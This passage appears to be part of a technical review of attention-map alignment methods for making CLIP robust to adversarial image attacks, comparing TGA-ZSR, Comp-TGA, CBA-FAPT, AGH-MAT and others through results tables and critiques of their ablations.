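Yu and colleagues tested the second sentence by replacing it with one that has no negation and no class name. The figures are averages over the 16 datasets, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD at 1/255.

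| Second sentence | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.45 | 56.48 |
| A sentence such as "This is the background of the photo" | 43.24 | 55.10 |
| "This is not a photo of a [class]" | 44.46 | 55.44 |

The plain background sentence gives 1.79 of the 3.01 points, so more than half of the benefit doesn't depend on negation. The negated sentence adds another 1.22, but the standard deviation of Comp-TGA's robust accuracy is 0.76, so this is suggestive but not conclusive. The negated sentence also names the class, which the background sentence doesn't, and that difference could matter more than the word "not".

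A better control would use the class sentence twice, which is what Comp-TGA would amount to if CLIP ignored "not". If robust accuracy still rose, the shape of the formula would explain the gain. This is plausible because the loss formulas multiply raw similarities, not maps scaled from 0 to 1. With similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, the factor 1 − A_non would lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for every patch. The complementary map would then be little more than a scaled-down class map, whatever the second sentence was.

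### Results at a radius of 1/255

The table gives the averages over the 16 datasets under 100-step PGD, along with training memory and time. FT-Clean and FT-Adv are plain fine-tuning of CLIP on clean and attacked images, respectively.

| Method | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Memory (MB) | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 4.90 | 64.42 | – | – |
| FT-Clean | 7.05 | 54.37 | 6,561 | 0.21 |
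| FT-Adv | 28.83 | 43.36 | 10,859 | 0.60 |
| TeCoA | 28.06 | 45.81 | 12,873 | 0.65 |
| FARE | 18.25 | 59.85 | 9,821 | 0.25 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.51 | 46.60 | 18,449 | 1.06 |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09 | 56.44 | 16,265 | 0.96 |
| Comp-TGA | 44.46 | 55.44 | 16,293 | 1.10 |

TGA-ZSR beats PMG-AFT by 9.58 points of robust accuracy and 9.84 points of clean accuracy. Defences often raise one and lower the other, so gains on both are unusual. Both new methods also have higher clean accuracy than FT-Clean, which was trained only on clean images. Only FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean accuracy, but it is far less robust.

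Comp-TGA still leads without Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet and the tissue slides, which are poor tests of zero-shot robustness. Its robust average on the other 13 datasets is 43.40%, compared with 41.00% for TGA-ZSR and 30.99% for PMG-AFT. It does better than PMG-AFT on all 13, with a lead that ranges from about 3 points on aircraft and 4 on satellite images to 24 on CIFAR-10.

Comp-TGA's improvement over TGA-ZSR is narrower, with a gain of 2.37 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 1.00 point in clean accuracy. More than half of the robust gain comes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the datasets with very small images, where it gains between 5 and 9 points. It gains an average of 1.29 points on the other 13 datasets. A better outline of the foreground ought to help just as much on larger images, so this pattern is slightly at odds with Yu and colleagues' explanation.

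Training with TGA-ZSR takes about 25% more memory and about 50% more time per batch than TeCoA, because it also runs both models on the clean images. It uses slightly less memory and time than PMG-AFT. The complementary map adds only 28 MB and 0.14 seconds. Yu and colleagues have also rewritten their code since 2024, which cut TGA-ZSR's memory use by 23%. The frozen model and the maps, which require the true label, are needed only in training, so the finished model classifies images with the same amount of computation as ordinary CLIP.

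### Which loss does the work

The refinement loss contributes little in the ablations, although it should matter most if the reasoning behind the method is right, since it is the term that repairs the map of the attacked image. For TGA-ZSR, adding the refinement loss to the classification loss raises robust accuracy by 2.26 points, and then adding the constraint loss raises it by another 10.25. For Comp-TGA, the two gains are 1.24 and 13.77 points.

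The order in which researchers add two terms can affect how much each appears to contribute. An appendix to the journal paper includes a run of Comp-TGA without the refinement loss, which helps to check this. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which is roughly the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

| Losses in Comp-TGA | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Surviving share |
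|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 29.45 | 44.97 | 65% |
| With refinement | 30.69 | 46.68 | 66% |
| With constraint | 42.69 | 55.19 | 77% |
| With both | 44.46 | 55.44 | 80% |

The constraint loss alone accounts for 13.24 of the 15.01 points gained with both losses. The refinement loss adds 1.24 points on its own and 1.77 when added to the constraint loss. For comparison, robust accuracy differs by up to 1.39 points among the classification-only run, FT-Adv and TeCoA, which all use classification training on attacked images. The ablation gives no standard deviations, so the refinement loss may add very little.

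The constraint loss compares two maps of the same clean image, so it isn't "enforcing attention consistency between clean and adversarial examples", which is how Yu and colleagues explain the large gain. The two map losses together have a 10.47-point effect on clean accuracy, but Yu and colleagues attribute all of it to the constraint loss, which accounts for 8.76 points when added last.

The model still trains on attacked images through the classification loss, so these runs show that matching clean maps makes ordinary adversarial fine-tuning work much better, not that it makes CLIP robust by itself.

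### TGA-ZSR depends heavily on its weights

It is less clear whether TGA-ZSR needs both the refinement loss and the constraint loss. With the refinement loss off and the constraint weight β at 0.10, its robust accuracy was 26.72%, lower than with the classification loss alone. Its clean accuracy was 58.98%, so only 45% of its correct answers survived the attack. A constraint this strong may keep the copy too close to the original CLIP, which is accurate on clean images but very easy to attack. However, 0.10 is twice the weight that TGA-ZSR normally uses, and Yu and colleagues don't report a run with the constraint loss alone at 0.05.

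Small changes to the weights matter a great deal:

| α (refinement) | β (constraint) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 42.09 | 56.44 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 40.43 | 56.86 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 32.31 | 54.63 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 37.28 | 55.96 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 40.16 | 56.88 |

Raising the refinement weight α from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers robust accuracy by almost ten points and leaves TGA-ZSR slightly below PMG-AFT. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop, since the standard deviation at the chosen setting is only 0.12. The drop is also about four times the 2.26 points credited to the whole refinement term, so the two losses interact too strongly for their separate gains of 2.26 and 10.25 points to be added up.

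Yu and colleagues rightly chose the weights using a held-out fifth of Tiny-ImageNet's training images, without consulting the other datasets. Still, using TGA-ZSR with different training data will probably require a new search for the weights. Comp-TGA is much less sensitive to its weights. Changing either one by 0.01 left robust accuracy between 43.76% and 44.22%, compared with 44.46% at the chosen setting. This stability may be a better argument for the complementary map than the 2.37-point gain.

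### How a loss on clean images could help under attack

The constraint loss helps partly by limiting forgetting. Fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet damages CLIP even without attacks, as the FT-Clean row shows. In an extreme case, clean photographs of food, accuracy falls from 83.89% for undefended CLIP to 47.10% for FT-Clean and 27.74% for FT-Adv. A model that misclassifies a clean photograph will rarely classify the attacked version correctly. Comp-TGA reaches 54.01% on the clean food photographs and 33.57% on the attacked ones, compared with 12.55% on the attacked ones for FT-Adv.

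A rough calculation suggests that the rise in clean accuracy explains about half of the constraint loss's effect. With the classification loss alone, 65% of correct answers survived the attack. If that share had stayed the same while clean accuracy rose to 55.19%, robust accuracy would have reached about 36%, a gain of nearly 7 points. The actual gain was 13.24 points, so correct answers must also have become harder for PGD to change.

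The results on Tiny-ImageNet support the same conclusion. The models trained on this dataset, so forgetting should hardly matter there. Comp-TGA's clean accuracy is only 2.2 points higher than FT-Adv's (76.07% versus 73.83%), but its robust accuracy is 17.6 points higher (69.22% versus 51.59%).

Nothing in the constraint loss obviously explains this second effect. Perhaps staying close to the original CLIP on clean images steers the classification loss towards features that hold up better under attack. A less welcome possibility is gradient masking, with gradients that mislead PGD. (Comp-TGA's lead over PMG-AFT almost disappears under AutoAttack, as discussed below.)

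It is also unclear whether the constraint has to involve a map. A loss that matched the clean image's whole patch vectors, or its embedding, would also keep the copy near the original, without text. Yu and colleagues don't report testing such a loss. Replacing the text-guided map with Grad-CAM removed nearly all of the gain, so some property of the text-guided map may matter.

### Whether the maps moved off the object

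The eight example images that motivated the method come without an average, but the journal paper's appendix has a related measurement. Yu and colleagues compared the maps with outlines of the objects in ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs in which every pixel has a label. They used a soft version of IoU:

soft IoU = Σ AᵢMᵢ / Σ (Aᵢ + Mᵢ − AᵢMᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and Mᵢ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The table gives results for the 919-class version.

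| Map | Original CLIP, clean | Original CLIP, attacked | Trained copy, clean | Trained copy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided | 0.2907 | 0.2834 | 0.2914 | 0.2903 |
| Complementary | 0.3509 | 0.3516 | 0.3568 | 0.3569 |

The complementary map fits the objects better than the text-guided one, by about 0.06, but it remains uncertain how good either map is. A map with the value 1 everywhere contains no information, yet it would score the object's share of the picture, which is high for a large object.

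The attack has a surprisingly small effect, lowering the original CLIP's text-guided score by 0.007, and by 0.007 and 0.011 on the two smaller versions of ImageNet-S. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their claim that attacks shift the map. But in their main experiments, PGD at 1/255 cuts undefended CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.15% to 1.24%. If they used a similar attack here, it left almost every prediction wrong but hardly changed how well the average map fits the object.

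The measure may miss some movement. The score can stay the same when a hot spot moves from one part of the background to another, or from a dog's head to its body, and soft IoU responds weakly when a map is diffuse. Still, this is the only measurement reported over whole datasets, and it gives much weaker evidence that attention leaves the object than the eight examples do.

For the complementary map, the original CLIP's score changes by less than 0.001 under attack on each of the three versions of ImageNet-S, and on two of them it rises slightly. By this measure, Comp-TGA's refinement loss has almost no damage to correct, which would fit the one or two points it adds.

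## Aligning maps of both the image and the text

TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA retrain every weight of CLIP's image encoder and align only maps of the image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce CBA-FAPT in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*. This method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and aligns two maps, one over the image patches and one over the words of the class sentence. The earlier method AGH-MAT also aligns maps of both the image and the text, but to protect CLIP from attacks that change both.

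### Tuning prompts instead of weights

Prompt tuning freezes a model and trains a few extra input vectors, called prompts. In the simplest version for CLIP, learned vectors replace the words "a photo of a" in front of the class name. Adversarial prompt tuning trains the prompts on attacked images. It has the same two nested optimization problems as ordinary adversarial training, but the outer one adjusts only the prompts.

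Text prompts can reduce the harm from an attack only by changing the text embeddings. They can't change how far the attack moves the image embedding, because the image encoder never receives them. CBA-FAPT also puts prompts into the image encoder, where they affect how CLIP processes an attacked image. In each of the first nine layers, it places two learned vectors alongside the class token and the 49 patch tokens. A projection turns these image prompts into prompts for the text encoder. The image prompts contain 2 × 9 × 768 = 13,824 numbers, compared with roughly 88 million weights in the image encoder.

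Prompts have so few parameters that they can be trained on very little data, in this case 1 to 16 images per class, but they can still overfit. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, found that overfitting limited accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports that adversarial prompt tuning improves robustness on the classes seen in training but generalises poorly beyond them. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, instead use LoRA, which also trains few parameters, in the form of small low-rank corrections to the weights.

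### Building the bidirectional map

The map starts from what the class token receives in the last layer of the image encoder. The attention step gives it a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors,

o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ

where λᵢ is the softmax self-attention weight on patch i. Feng and colleagues reject these weights because they are too sparse, with most of the weight on a few patches. They use the cosine similarity between the class token's query q and the patch's key kᵢ instead:

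λᵢ = q·kᵢ / (‖q‖‖kᵢ‖)

They call this the forward part of the map. The backward part is a weight for each of the channels of o, equal to the derivative of the image-text score S with respect to that channel:

w_c = ∂S/∂o_c

The value of the map at patch i combines the two:

Aᵢ = Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic = λᵢ (w·vᵢ)

The second form shows that each patch's value is the product of two numbers. One measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, and the other measures how much the patch's content would raise the score. Unlike Grad-CAM, the map keeps its negative values, so the alignment also covers evidence against the class.

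The table works through four patches, with made-up numbers.

| | Dog | Grass | Tree | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled product of query and key | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Softmax weight | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| w·v | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Map with softmax weights | 0.155 | 0.011 | −0.011 | 0.001 |
| Map with cosine similarities | 0.100 | 0.030 | −0.030 | 0.010 |

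The grass gets 30% of the dog's value with the cosine but only 7% with the softmax. A denser map gives a training loss more patches to work with, which is a reasonable argument for it. But Feng and colleagues also call it more faithful, which is hard to accept because CLIP uses the softmax weights. If the class token draws on only a few patches, a sparse map is accurate. A cosine can also be negative, unlike a softmax weight, so a patch with a negative cosine and helpful content would count against the class in the map while slightly raising the score in the model.

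The map has one clear advantage over the text-guided map of Yu and colleagues, which is that it uses the last layer's value vectors, and the model uses these to make its prediction. Its drawback, shared with Grad-CAM, is that training requires second derivatives unless the code treats the channel weights as constants. The paper doesn't specify whether its code does this, and it reports no training times.

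### The two losses

For the image, the loss is the L2 distance between the map of the clean image and the map of the attacked one. For the text, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two word maps. The total is

L = L_nat + 5 · L_adv + 0.05 · L_VAA + 0.03 · L_TAA

L_nat and L_adv are the classification losses on clean and attacked images, L_VAA is the image-map loss and L_TAA the text-map loss.

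Feng and colleagues use different distances for image and text maps because image maps are smooth and spread out, while text maps put most of their weight on a few important words. KL divergence rises sharply when an important word loses almost all its weight. If a map over two words goes from (0.70, 0.30) to (0.90, 0.10), the L2 distance is 0.28 and the KL divergence is 0.15. If it goes from (0.79, 0.21) to (0.99, 0.01), the L2 distance is still 0.28, but the KL divergence is 0.46.

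KL divergence requires positive values that add up to 1, but the bidirectional map has negative values. The map must therefore be normalised first, perhaps with a softmax, whose temperature would affect how sharply the loss reacts.

CBA-FAPT computes both maps in each loss from the model being trained, whereas TGA-ZSR takes its target from the frozen original CLIP. CBA-FAPT therefore doesn't need a second model, and because CLIP's weights stay frozen, less of its pretrained knowledge can be lost. But the map losses don't prevent the clean map from changing during training. The L2 loss also falls if both maps shrink, for example because the score has become less sensitive to every channel.

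### Why the text map moves when only the image changes

Feng and colleagues report as a key finding that an attack on the image alone also shifts the map over the words, which they call a "critical cross-modal vulnerability". Their evidence is an example figure, without an average over a dataset or a comparison with random noise. They suggest that the shift happens through the gradients, because the attack changes the score, which in turn changes the channel weights.

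An attack on the image can change the text map only through w, because CLIP's text encoder never receives the image. The encoder's queries, keys and values are therefore exactly the same for the clean and the attacked image, and the learned text prompts don't depend on the image either. A text map made only from the forward part wouldn't change.

The way w changes follows from the formula for the cosine. Write u for the image embedding, scaled to unit length, and t for the text embedding, with t̂ its unit-length version. Then

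∂S/∂t = (u − S·t̂) / ‖t‖

The bracketed term is the part of the image embedding perpendicular to the text embedding. Backpropagating this vector through the last part of the text encoder, which the attack doesn't change, gives the channel weights for the text. Unless the image embedding moves only in directions that this backward pass maps to zero, the raw text map has to change. Some shift therefore follows from the map's definition and isn't evidence that the attack has disrupted anything on the text side.

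The formula also suggests that nearly all of the map's shift comes from the image embedding turning towards something else, rather than from the fall in the score. The length of the bracket is √(1 − S²). If S drops from 0.29 to 0.22, roughly the gap between the best-matching class and the average class, the length increases only from 0.957 to 0.975, or 2%.

The text loss could still improve robustness, even though the shift it corrects is partly an artefact. This is because it amounts to a penalty on the movement of the image embedding, with more weight on the directions to which the text encoder responds. TRAG explicitly penalises much the same movement. However, training could also lower the text loss by finding text prompts that make the map less responsive.

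A shift in the text map would be more informative in a model such as LLaVA, where image and text tokens pass through the same layers. For CLIP, it would help to know whether successful attacks shift the text map more than failed attacks that move the image embedding equally far.

### Results against FAP

The main baseline is FAP, a method by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that also learns prompts for both encoders and constrains the features, but does not use maps. Feng and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/32 and 11 datasets. They trained with two-step PGD and tested with 100-step PGD, both at a radius of 1/255, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They did not run AutoAttack.

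When both methods were trained and tested on the same dataset, CBA-FAPT had higher average accuracy than FAP on both clean and attacked images, whether they had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training images per class. FAP did worst with one or two images per class, when its accuracy on attacked images was close to zero on some datasets, such as flowers.

For the cross-dataset test, they trained on 16 images from each ImageNet class and tested on ImageNet and the other ten datasets. The other baselines in the table are AdvVP, which learns only image prompts, and AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe, which learn prompts for both encoders. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

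| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 61.91 | 4.26 | 7% |
| AdvVP | 43.69 | 13.56 | 31% |
| AdvVLP | 48.22 | 23.25 | 48% |
| AdvMaPLe | 48.03 | 23.93 | 50% |
| FAP | 47.76 | 24.23 | 51% |
| CBA-FAPT | 49.67 | 24.69 | 50% |

CBA-FAPT beats FAP by 0.46 points in robust accuracy. It has the highest robust accuracy on 7 of the 11 datasets, though on one of these, the scene dataset SUN397, it beats FAP by only 0.03 points. The table has no standard deviations, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from a lead of this size.

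The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack is also slightly lower than FAP's, so the extra robust accuracy comes from higher accuracy on clean images.

Retraining the whole encoder seems to give much more protection. On attacked food photographs, CBA-FAPT scores 19.80%, while Comp-TGA scored 33.57% in its own paper with the same number of PGD steps and the same radius. On clean food photographs, CBA-FAPT scores higher, at 58.07% to 54.01%. The two methods used different training images, so the comparison is rough.

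### What each loss adds

CBA-FAPT does better in the base-to-new test. This test splits each dataset's classes into two halves, trains on 16 images from each class in one half (the base classes), and tests on both. The table gives the average percentages over the 11 datasets, with the losses added one at a time.

| | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 |
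| Loss on attacked images only | 60.38 | 30.69 | 46.18 | 20.25 |
| With loss on clean images | 69.11 | 35.72 | 51.74 | 23.38 |
| With image-map loss | 69.32 | 36.45 | 53.42 | 24.17 |
| With text-map loss (full CBA-FAPT) | 70.74 | 38.22 | 55.74 | 25.44 |

CBA-FAPT and FAP perform almost equally on the base classes. CBA-FAPT achieves its best result on the new classes, where it leads by 6.16 points on clean images and 3.58 points on attacked ones.

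The maps account for only part of that lead. Trained with only the two classification losses, the model already beats FAP on the new classes by 1.52 points of robust accuracy, and the two map losses add another 2.06. The clean-image loss adds 5.03 points of robust accuracy on the base classes and 3.13 on the new ones, more than both map losses together, although Feng and colleagues describe this effect as slight.

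The text-map loss adds more than the image-map loss in all four columns. This fits better with the text loss acting as a penalty on the image embedding than with an attack mainly disrupting the image map and the text map following. No run uses the text loss without the image loss, so the order in which they were added may matter. There is also no run that penalises the embedding's movement directly.

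On the new classes, the map losses raise clean accuracy by 4.00 points but hardly change the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, which goes from 45.2% to 45.6%. On the base classes this share rises a little more, from 51.7% to 54.0%. A loss that compares clean and attacked maps ought to affect mainly this share, but the map losses seem to help the prompts generalise at least as much as they help them resist attacks.

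### AGH-MAT and attacks on the text

An attacker may also be able to change the text. This threat is more realistic for tasks such as image search, where the text comes from outside, than for zero-shot classification, where the user usually writes the class sentences. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that defences trained against image attacks are inadequate when the attacker changes both image and text, and proposes adversarial training on both.

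Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) add map alignment to this kind of training in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*, a workshop paper at the CVPR computer vision conference. They report two effects in attacked examples. Cross-modal attention shift is a change in how image regions and words match each other, and self-attention distortion is a change in how tokens within one modality attend to one another. Their method, AGH-MAT, has a module for each effect.

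The bidirectional attention alignment module uses the text-guided image map, as TGA-ZSR does, and adds an image-guided text map. It aligns the maps of clean and attacked examples in the model being trained, and uses the original CLIP as a constraint to preserve the model's ability to generalise. If the text map is computed by comparing each word's feature to the image embedding, then, like CBA-FAPT's, it will shift whenever the image embedding moves, even if the text is unchanged.

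The hierarchical self-attention fusion module combines geometric detail, such as edges, from early layers with more semantic features from late layers to make the attention pattern spatially consistent across layers. The idea is plausible because a small change to the pixels may have grown less by the early layers than by the late ones. The module also works on something closer to the prediction than a text-guided map is.

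Chen and colleagues report superior performance on 15 datasets, both on the kind of data used in training and zero-shot. In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) separately compared differently trained CLIP image encoders by putting them into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacking the images with 100 steps of APGD. All the defences used a training radius of 2/255. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human captions, for describing COCO photographs, and percentage accuracy for answering VQAv2 questions.

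| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 108.5 | 55.6 | 31.1 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 23.1 |
| AGH-MAT | 110.5 | 57.2 | 29.9 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 24.5 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

AGH-MAT scores slightly higher than TGA-ZSR in every column except COCO at 4/255. The differences are small for a test on 500 images. Its 1.1-point lead on VQAv2 at 2/255 amounts to five or six questions. The results on Flickr30k and TextVQA look similar, with AGH-MAT ahead by 0.5 to 1.8 points under attack.

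Liu and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce five chosen sentences, such as a false earthquake warning. They used 20 images for each sentence and 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded on all 100 images with undefended CLIP, on 5 with TGA-ZSR and on 3 with AGH-MAT.

Neither test covers what distinguishes AGH-MAT, because the attacks change only the image and LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. But the tests do show that a large gain doesn't require the extra alignment. Liu and colleagues' method, AdPO, which doesn't compare maps, beats AGH-MAT by 16.1 points on VQAv2 at 2/255. AdPO trains the image encoder inside a small image-chat model, which learns to prefer its own description of the clean image to its description of the attacked one. Training with a language model attached may give AdPO an advantage on these tasks, although LLaVA uses a different language model.

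### Using a map at test time

A-TPT, the method in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026), looks for a map that survives the attack and uses it to correct the prediction for each image at test time. It doesn't train maps to match, and it needs no adversarial training.

A-TPT starts from gradient attention rollout, which multiplies each layer's attention weights by the derivatives of a class score with respect to those weights, then multiplies the layers together. Under attack, this map breaks up into scattered peaks because the derivatives change quickly with the image. A-TPT replaces the derivatives with one weight per token, the inner product of the token's vector and the gradient of the score with respect to that vector, with negative values set to zero. Summing over the whole vector evens out some of the fluctuations. A-TPT also uses only the last two layers.

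It then makes several altered views of the image, distorting regions with low map values more than those with high values. This is meant to disrupt the attack without destroying details, such as a bird's beak, that matter when the classes are similar. It keeps the views with the most confident predictions, tunes the text prompts to make those predictions more confident, and takes a weighted average of the results.

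The weight of a view is exp(−TV), where TV, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring patches of its map. A two-by-two block of ones on a background of zeros has a TV of 8, while four separate ones away from the edges have a TV of 16. On maps with values of this size, the view with the block would have about 3,000 times the weight of the other.

Hai and colleagues report that A-TPT outperforms existing test-time methods on nine datasets, for both clean and attacked images. However, computing the map requires a class score, and the true class is unknown at test time. Their measurements show that an attack often pushes the true class out of the model's top predictions. The weighting also treats smoothness as a sign of reliability, so a completely flat map, which highlights nothing, would receive the largest weight.

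## Whether aligning with text does better than vision alone

Yu and colleagues credit the text for much of TGA-ZSR's gain. When they replaced the text-guided map with a Grad-CAM map, which they call "vision-based", robust accuracy fell by more than 12 points. That experiment compares two kinds of map inside the same CLIP model, so it doesn't test whether training CLIP with text makes it more robust than training on images alone, or whether image-text models gain more from map alignment than classifiers without a text encoder. Other experiments offer less direct evidence on those two questions.

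### Grad-CAM in place of the text-guided map

The table compares the Grad-CAM run with four others from the same paper. The figures are averages over the 16 datasets under 100-step PGD at 1/255.

| Map losses | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (classification loss only) | 29.45 | 44.97 |
| Grad-CAM map | 29.47 | 45.02 |
| Text-guided map, cosine distance | 29.57 | 45.04 |
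| Text-guided map, L1 distance | 29.54 | 45.05 |
| Text-guided map, L2 distance (TGA-ZSR) | 41.96 | 56.48 |

Yu and colleagues compare the Grad-CAM run with PMG-AFT, which did slightly better on both measures, and take the similar results as evidence that their pipeline works even without text. The run with no map loss is a better baseline, and Grad-CAM beats it by only 0.02 points of robust accuracy. Their 2026 paper repeats the Grad-CAM result and interpretation.

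The two runs' robust accuracies differ by at most 0.21 points on each of the 16 datasets. On most of these datasets, the standard deviation across repeated runs of TGA-ZSR is larger than 0.21 points. If the Grad-CAM loss had really competed with the classification loss, it would probably have helped on some datasets and hurt on others, even if it was useless on average. It seems more likely that the Grad-CAM loss hardly affected the training.

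The runs with cosine and L1 distance support this. They used the same text and kind of map as TGA-ZSR but also gained nothing. So text in the map is not enough to produce the gain, and something about the L2 loss matters too.

The loss weights could explain all three failures. Yu and colleagues tuned the weights for the text-guided map with L2 distance, and they report no new search for Grad-CAM. Since TGA-ZSR is so sensitive to its weights, weights chosen for one loss are a poor test of another. The losses can also differ in scale. If the code enlarges the maps before comparing them, the L2 distance grows while the cosine distance and the average L1 distance stay roughly the same, so the same weight gives the L2 loss far more influence than the other two.

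Grad-CAM can also fail in CLIP's vision transformers because the score doesn't depend on the final patch vectors. A Grad-CAM map computed from those vectors is blank for every image, so both map losses would be zero and have no effect on training. The text-guided map uses the same vectors, so someone could easily use them for Grad-CAM by mistake. The paper doesn't specify which layer it uses for Grad-CAM.

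Another possible cause is that the code left out the second derivatives needed to train on a Grad-CAM map. They take extra memory and time, and the code may have omitted them by treating the channel weights as constants. Some heatmap software returns the map as plain numbers, and a loss computed from those has no gradient at all. The paper gives the training time and memory of TGA-ZSR but not of the Grad-CAM run, so readers can't use those measurements to tell whether the run included second derivatives.

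Even well-tuned Grad-CAM wouldn't isolate the effect of text. If Yu and colleagues computed the Grad-CAM map from CLIP's class score, which seems likely, both maps depended on the text. A map of the class token's self-attention weights would be a cleaner vision-only control.

The text-guided loss also acts on the patch vectors more directly than a Grad-CAM loss does. Its gradient with respect to patch vector i is

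( (Aᵢ − A₀ᵢ) / ‖A − A₀‖ ) · g(t)

where A is the trained model's map, A₀ the original model's map and g(t) the text embedding. Each training step therefore pushes the patch vector along g(t), back towards the similarity it had in the original CLIP. This is a partial form of feature matching, and it could help to preserve CLIP's abilities whatever the direction g(t) means.

Since the text encoder stays frozen and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, the text in TGA-ZSR's map losses amounts to 200 fixed vectors. One control would replace them with 200 random vectors of the same length. Another would use the original CLIP's average image embedding for each class, which would make the map purely visual. If either worked as well as the text vectors, the gain would come from keeping the patch features from shifting, and language would contribute little.

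### Training CLIP with class names, captions or no text

Waseda and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of whether text helps, although their method, QT-AFT, matches embeddings, not maps. The standard version adds captions to FARE's image-only loss, and they built another that adds class names instead. They trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD at 4/255, and tested it with AutoAttack at the same radius. The table also includes TeCoA. The last two columns are averages over 16 other datasets.

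| Training signal | Robust, ImageNet (%) | Robust, other datasets (%) | Clean, other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names (TeCoA) | 32.8 | 21.8 | 43.3 |
| Images (FARE) | 20.0 | 22.4 | 50.3 |
| Images and class names | 26.9 | 23.3 | 49.7 |
| Images and captions (QT-AFT) | 19.6 | 25.8 | 51.6 |

Adding class names to FARE raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet, whose classes the model had trained on, but by only 0.9 points on the other datasets. Captions didn't help on ImageNet, but they raised robust accuracy on the other datasets by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.3. This suggests that the kind of text matters more than whether text is used at all. TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA both use class names, which added little here beyond the training classes.

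The gain from captions is fairly consistent. QT-AFT has higher robust accuracy than FARE on 15 of the 16 datasets. The exception is PCAM, a set of tissue slides that is a poor test of robustness, where FARE scores 48.0% with or without an attack. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is about 20.7% for FARE, 22.2% with class names and 24.6% with captions.

Waseda and colleagues attribute the result to what the attacks damage during training. For 10,000 clean ImageNet images, the average cosine similarity was 0.285 with the class name and 0.313 with the caption. The table shows how much different training attacks lowered these similarities.

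| Attack aimed at | Similarity to class name | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Original image | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Original image and caption | 0.171 | 0.091 |

An attack on the class name leaves much of the image's match with the caption intact, so training on such attacks does less to teach a model to protect the rest of the picture. An attack on the caption can disrupt the match for the grass, the colours and the second animal as well as the labelled object. This explanation is plausible, but these similarities don't test it because they describe the attacks, not the trained models.

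The captions also bring in outside knowledge, because InternVL-2.5-8B, a large image-chat model, generated them. FARE had no comparable help, so part of the gain may come from learning a stronger model's descriptions of the images. With captions from a model that has about a quarter of the parameters, robust accuracy was 24.7%, still above FARE's.

Training with captions also uses a different form of loss from training with class names. With class names, each image has to match one of 1,000 fixed sentences, while with captions it has to match its own caption better than the captions of the other images in a batch of 128. Some of the 2.5-point difference between the two versions could come from the loss rather than the richer wording.

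Waseda and colleagues then removed different kinds of words from the captions.

| Captions | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.8 | 51.6 |
| Nouns only | 25.6 | 51.1 |
| Without function words | 24.9 | 50.7 |
| Without adjectives and adverbs | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| Shuffled words | 24.0 | 49.9 |
| Without nouns | 23.2 | 49.9 |

They conclude that adjectives and adverbs contribute to robustness, because removing them lowers the score by 1.5 points. But keeping only the nouns also removes adjectives and adverbs, and it lowers the score by just 0.2 points. These results are hard to reconcile unless differences of about a point can arise by chance, and the table gives no standard deviations. If they can, the 0.9 points from class names could also be chance. The gain from captions looks more reliable, since every version of the captions beats FARE's 22.4%, even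 the one without nouns.

The most striking result is on textures, where class names are adjectives such as "striped". Removing the nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. However, all twelve texture scores in this comparison match multiples of 1/96 to within rounding. The paper describes tests on 1,000 images per dataset, but these scores look like results from 96 images, in which case the improvement is six images.

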